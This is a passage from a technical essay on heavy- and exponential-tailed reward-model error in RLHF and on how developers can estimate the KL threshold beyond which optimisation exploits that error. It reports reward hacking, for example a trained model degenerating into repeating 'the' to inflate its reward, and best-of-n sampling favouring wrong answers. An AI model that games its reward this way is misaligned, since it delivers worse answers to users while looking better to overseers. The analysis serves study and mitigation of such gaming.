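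Even rare loops could raise the threshold. Suppose one base answer in 1,000 has a stopping probability of 0.0005 per token instead of 0.005, and the reward still rises by 0.001 per repeated token. Without a length limit, βc would be 2 instead of 0.20. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, these answers would make up about 8% of the optimal policy's output at β = 1 and nearly all of it at β = 0.4. The result depends on how the reward model scores very long answers, and a model that penalises repetition would prevent it.

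### Do reward models favour longer answers?

Reward models often respond to length, but the evidence does not support a constant bonus per token. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on human preferences and fitted a flexible curve of reward against length. Their ordinary model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, agreed with people 81% of the time when they preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. The fitted reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly.

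If the bias stops growing at 100 tokens, its ceiling is B = 100c. With a mean base length of 200 tokens, 1/λ is about 200c, so the ceiling is half of 1/λ and no threshold would be visible. A length bias produces a recognisable threshold only if it keeps growing over many times the usual length. The answers in this experiment were short (the ordinary Qwen model's choices among eight averaged 148 tokens), so the curve doesn't show how reward models treat answers of several thousand tokens. It also measures the proxy reward rather than the error, and some longer answers may deserve their higher scores.

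Newer reward models can have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They compared an incorrect answer with a concise correct answer, averaging 171 words, and with a verbose correct answer, averaging 477. An older model based on DeBERTa, a small pre-chatbot language model, performed at chance when the correct answer was concise but usually preferred the correct answer when it was verbose. Several newer models preferred the correct answer less often when it was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this can overcorrect.

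A preference for short answers can't produce an exponential tail, because an answer can't be shorter than zero tokens, which limits the gain from shortening. It can still do damage, as in one run in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), where the mean response length fell from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49.

The sign that matters here is the one within a prompt, and a developer who measures the bias over a whole dataset may also get it wrong. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published length correction on five reward models. Over a pooled set of general instructions, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Within single prompts, however, the four strongest models had negative correlations after the correction, and on mathematics problems all five had positive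 ones.

Length does grow in some training runs. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* also reports runs without an effective KL penalty in which mean length rose to about 4,900 tokens, from about 1,900 on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones. According to the paper, this could reflect useful detail, an incentive to be verbose or exploitation of the reward, and the length cap may have affected the results. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), length grew without settling when the researchers removed a length penalty from their full reward, and shrank to almost nothing under a simpler reward for correct outcomes.

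Such growth does not require an exponential error. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a reward between 0 and 1, based on the share of listed criteria that an answer met. The gains were largest on criteria that an answer meets by containing certain content. These criteria were associated with longer answers that made more claims, and with lower quality as rated by judges who did not use the list. A reward with this range could rise by 0.001 per token for at most 1,000 tokens.

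Where a constant bias exists, a developer can subtract a fixed amount per token from the reward. In the geometric example, subtracting 0.0005 halves the threshold to about 0.10, and subtracting 0.001 or more removes it. But this corrects only the error from length. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with β = 0.02 and a length penalty of varying strength. The strongest penalty reduced the mean length from 204 tokens to 170. The model's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy both stayed at the base model's level. This is probably because shorter answers leave less room for expressions of doubt, which reward models tend to score lower anyway. If the reward error from overconfidence or some other flaw also has an exponential tail, its threshold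 remains after the length bias is removed.

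## Can the tail rate of a real reward model be measured?

In the length example, the tail rate λ followed from the stopping probability and the bias per token. A learned reward model has no such formula, so a developer has to estimate λ by sampling outputs from the base policy, scoring them and measuring how quickly high scores become rare. Suppose at first that true value is constant, so that scores differ only because of error.

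### Three estimators

The simplest estimator is the mean excess, the average amount by which samples scoring above a high level u exceed it. Because an exponential tail is memoryless, this average is 1/λ at every level, which is also the critical coefficient βc. With k samples above u, the standard error is about 1/√k of the estimate, so 100 samples give βc to within about 10% and 10,000 give it to within about 1%. If 1% of outputs score above u, collecting 10,000 of them requires a million samples in all.

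An exponential probability plot uses all levels at once by plotting the i-th highest of n scores against ln(n/i). The plot is a straight line with slope 1/λ if the tail is exponential, bends downwards if the tail is lighter, and bends upwards if it is heavier. The highest few points are the least reliable. For an exponential, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores has a mean of 1/λ regardless of the number of samples, and it exceeds 3/λ in 5% of cases. A single outlier is therefore weak evidence of a heavy tail.

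The last estimator uses best-of-n sampling. The lowest of n exponential errors averages 1/(nλ). By memorylessness, the other n − 1 errors start afresh from there, so the next-lowest is higher by 1/((n − 1)λ) on average, and so on up to a final gap of 1/λ. The expected maximum is the sum of these gaps,

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/λ ≈ (ln n + 0.58)/λ,

which grows by 1/λ for each unit of ln n. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy is at most ln n − 1 + 1/n, a bound that Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, take from earlier work. For a continuous reward the bound is exact, whatever the tail. The table compares an exponential with λ = 1 and a standard Gaussian.

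| n | KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-n, exponential | Tilted optimum at the same KL, exponential | Best-of-n, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,024 | 5.9 | 7.5 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 13.6 | 4.3 |

From each row to the next, n increases by a factor of roughly 60. The exponential maximum rises by about 4.1 each time, while the Gaussian maximum rises by 1.5 and then by 1.0. Plotted against ln n, the exponential maximum is therefore close to a straight line, and the Gaussian maximum flattens. For tails that fall like exp(−x^a) with a < 1, Zhang and colleagues show that the expected maximum grows like (ln n)^(1/a), so the curve steepens. The tilted policy has a higher mean than best-of-n because its mean is the highest attainable at its KL divergence. For both policies, the increase in the mean from one more nat of divergence approaches 1/λ.

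### When the estimates mislead

All three estimators measure how steeply the logarithm of the tail probability falls over the levels that the samples cover. They share the weakness that this steepness can differ from its limiting value. The next table gives the exact mean excess, which a developer with unlimited samples would find, for four errors that appeared earlier.

| Error | Above the top 10% level | Above the top 1% level | Above the top 0.1% level | True βc |
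|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, λ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamma, k = 100, λ = 1 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 1 |
| Extra factor x^(−3), λ = 1 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 10 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0 |

For the gamma error, a developer who used the top 1% would estimate βc as 4 and choose an unnecessarily strong penalty. The mistake is more dangerous with the extra factor x^(−3), because the estimate is then 0.57 and β = 0.7 looks safe, although no optimal policy exists at that β.

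A single mean excess cannot identify a Gaussian either, because it is positive for any error distribution. A Gaussian is distinguished by a mean excess that keeps falling as the level rises. But the gamma error's mean excess also falls, by 24% between the top 10% and the top 1%, compared with 28% for the Gaussian. In a sample of 16,000, the top 1% contains 160 scores and its mean excess has a standard error of about 8%, which is too large to separate the two declines. The sample would reveal the gamma's slight skew, but not that its tail eventually becomes exponential.

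A more elaborate method fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses. Its shape parameter, the tail index ξ, is positive for power laws, negative for tails with an upper limit and zero for exponential tails. But ξ is also zero for a Gaussian, so even a perfect estimate of ξ would not show whether λ is finite. When ξ is zero, the useful quantity is the distribution's scale, which is again the mean excess.

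Tail indices are hard to estimate. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) measured the tail index ξ for toxicity scores of text from four language models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise ξ by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The pilot had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test, even though it had only 100 scores above the chosen threshold. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ requires at least 1,570 such scores per condition, and recommends checking that the estimate is stable across neighbouring thresholds. In one comparison, a difference between two models looked convincing at only one of five thresholds.

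### How far samples reach

An exponential error exceeds ln(n)/λ with probability 1/n, so with n samples we can measure the tail only up to about that level. The level is about 9.7/λ for 16,000 samples, and doubling the number of samples raises it by only 0.7/λ. The optimal policy's errors can be much larger. The table gives the share of that policy's outputs with errors above 9.7 when λ = 1.

| β | Mean error | Share above 9.7 |
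|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.8% |
| 1.2 | 6 | 20% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 41% |
| 1.01 | 101 | 91% |

Observing an error of 101 would take about 7 × 10⁴³ samples. For β near βc, a developer therefore has to assume that the tail keeps the same rate beyond the sampled errors, which it may not. Suppose one output in a million comes from a flaw whose errors have λ = 0.5, while all other errors have λ = 1. The threshold for β is then 2 instead of 1, but 16,000 samples have less than a 2% chance of including one of the flawed outputs. Those samples also would not reveal a ceiling on the error at 20/λ, because without the ceiling the base policy would exceed that level only about twice in a billion outputs.

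Sampling from a partly optimised policy reaches further into the tail than sampling from the base policy. At tilt θ the error's rate is λ − θ, so n samples extend to about ln(n)/(λ − θ). With λ = 1 and β = 1.25, 16,000 samples reach 48, compared with 9.7 under the base policy. The mean error at several values of β also contains information about the threshold. For a gamma error with shape k, the reciprocal of the mean is (λ − θ)/k, which falls linearly in θ and reaches zero at θ = λ. In the example with k = 100, the means at β = 10 and β = 2 are 111 and 200. A line through their reciprocals reaches zero at θ = 1, the correct value, even though the histogram under the base policy looks Gaussian.

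This method requires training to reach the optimum at each β, and it fails for other error distributions. With the extra factor x^(−3), the means at β = 2 and β = 1.1 are 1.47 and 1.75. The line through their reciprocals gives a βc of about 0.33, a third of its true value.

### What Kwa and colleagues measured

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models that performed reasonably well on the RewardBench benchmark. One was a small OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B, and the other was Starling 7B-alpha. The researchers used them to score sequences of 1,024 tokens chosen uniformly at random, and text of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 7B-chat.

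| Reward model | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 random sequences | Approximately normal |
| Starling 7B | 16,000 texts from Llama | Approximately normal, with a left skew; the exponential plot bends downwards |
| Starling 7B | 30,000 random sequences | Heavier than normal; the exponential plot has an outlier |

Kwa and colleagues also used the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithm of x/u over all scores x above a level u. For a power law with exponent a, the estimate settles at 1/a. On the Llama texts it did not settle, so it gave no evidence of a power law. On the random sequences it stayed near 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated elsewhere, and they call the overall result for these inputs ambiguous.

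A Hill estimate of 0.20 does not necessarily indicate a power law, because an exact exponential starting at zero gives 0.18 when u is the level for the top 1% and 0.13 when it is the level for the top 0.1%. The estimate also depends on the reward's zero point, which is arbitrary for a learned reward. Adding 10/λ to every score lowers the 0.18 to 0.06, so a single Hill estimate is hard to interpret.

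Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama texts because Llama is a more realistic base policy than random tokens. This is the right choice, since the tail rate is defined under the base policy. They conclude that the reward models appear light-tailed. But they only tested whether the tails were heavy or light, and an exponential tail counts as light, so λ could still be finite and a critical coefficient could still exist.

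The downward bend in the exponential plot is evidence against an exponential tail over the range that 16,000 samples cover. It is weaker evidence about the far tail, because the gamma error with k = 100 would bend the same way. If that gamma is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, its critical coefficient is 0.1, at least as large as the penalty coefficients in the training runs described earlier. Each text also began with five random tokens, so the sample mixes many prompts, and each prompt has its own threshold. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether a fitted tail was stable across levels.

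They measured the proxy reward U, not the error X. U is the right quantity for deciding whether an optimal policy exists. If value and error are independent and U has a tail lighter than any exponential, the error cannot have an exponential tail either. But as the earlier example with swapped tail rates showed, measuring U alone is not enough to predict how much of a rise in proxy reward will come from value rather than error.

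Because random samples rarely include extreme scores, Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search for inputs that Starling rates highly. A policy that produced the highest-scoring input they found 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved like Llama, would be 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.026 in reward. That gain is small for such a large divergence, so the search did not find the enormous rewards at low divergence that a heavy tail would allow. The result is weaker evidence about an exponential tail, because many other texts may earn the same score, and their combined probability could be far higher than that of the one text found.

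In a further experiment, they deliberately added a heavy-tailed error to the reward. They trained Pythia 1B with a learned reward plus a bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared, and adjusted β to target a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later it consisted largely of that word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. Repeating the experiment with an exponential error of known λ could test both the estimators and the predicted threshold.

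### Measurements from 2026

Li, Qian and Mou (2026) examined the tail directly in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*. They had a small Llama model complete each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem 5,000 times, then scored the results with Skywork-Reward-V2, a recent reward model. The top 20% of scores closely followed a Gaussian tail, with R² values of 0.9957 and 0.9989 on a plot against Gaussian quantiles. Nine more partial answers gave similar results.

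These values favour a Gaussian over a pure exponential, which would give an R² of about 0.98 on such a plot. They are the best evidence here that a modern reward has a tail lighter than exponential for a fixed starting text. But 5,000 samples cover only events more common than about one in 5,000, and a gamma with a large k would also pass this test. Li and colleagues extrapolate the fitted Gaussian to predict the best score among larger numbers of samples. If the tail became exponential further out, the prediction would be too low by a growing margin as n increased, so large best-of-n runs could test for this.

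Results can also depend on how researchers scale the scores. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated a tail index for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found a wide range from light to heavy. But they had rescaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and they use "heavy" to mean that many responses score close to the maximum. A reward capped at 1 has no long upper tail, so the estimates don't provide a value for λ.

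Zhou had a related problem with toxicity scores that were probabilities. The estimated tail index for the top 5% was between 0.9 and 1.2, which suggests an extremely heavy tail, although a probability cannot exceed 1. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log odds, the estimates for the top 1% were between −0.18 and 0. The conversion is sensible for comparing models, but it changes the tail, so a developer who wants to calculate βc has to estimate λ on the scale of the reward used in training.

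### Separating error from value

Problems with checkable answers let us measure the error itself instead of the proxy reward. If only correctness matters, all wrong answers to a problem have the same true value, so any spread in their scores is error. The upper tail of those scores gives λ.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) collected data suitable for measuring a tail rate in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model, and separated correct from incorrect answers. They tested how well standard distributions fitted the scores as a whole, but did not estimate a tail rate. The table gives results for wrong answers to mathematics problems, scored by the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model.

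| Distribution | Upper tail | Share of problems where it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Gaussian | 23% |
| Skew-normal | Gaussian | 43% |
| Logistic | Exponential | 13% |
| Gumbel | Exponential | 8% |
| Laplace | Exponential | 0% |
| Johnson SU | Heavier than any exponential | 40% |

The three distributions with exponential tails fit worst. However, the skew-normal and Johnson SU distributions fit about equally well, even though the skew-normal allows an optimal policy at every positive β and the Johnson SU at none. Fits to whole distributions depend mostly on ordinary scores, so they cannot determine which kind of tail the rewards have.

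The separated scores reveal a link between error and value. In 71% of cases, wrong answers scored lower on average than correct ones, but their scores varied more. Drawing a few responses and keeping the highest-scoring one therefore favours correct answers, while drawing very many can favour wrong ones. Among the problems where this reversal occurred, accuracy with the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model fell from 16% with 32 draws to 4% with 8,192. Across all problems, accuracy rose from 33% to 37%. If both groups had exponential tails, the group with the smaller tail rate would set the threshold for β.

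Estimating that rate would require only the mean excess of the wrong answers' scores over several thresholds. With 9,000 wrong answers to a problem, the top 1% would provide 90 scores, enough to estimate 1/λ to within about 11% if the tail is already exponential there. The scores would extend only to about 9.1/λ, so applying the estimate to a policy close to βc would still require extrapolation.
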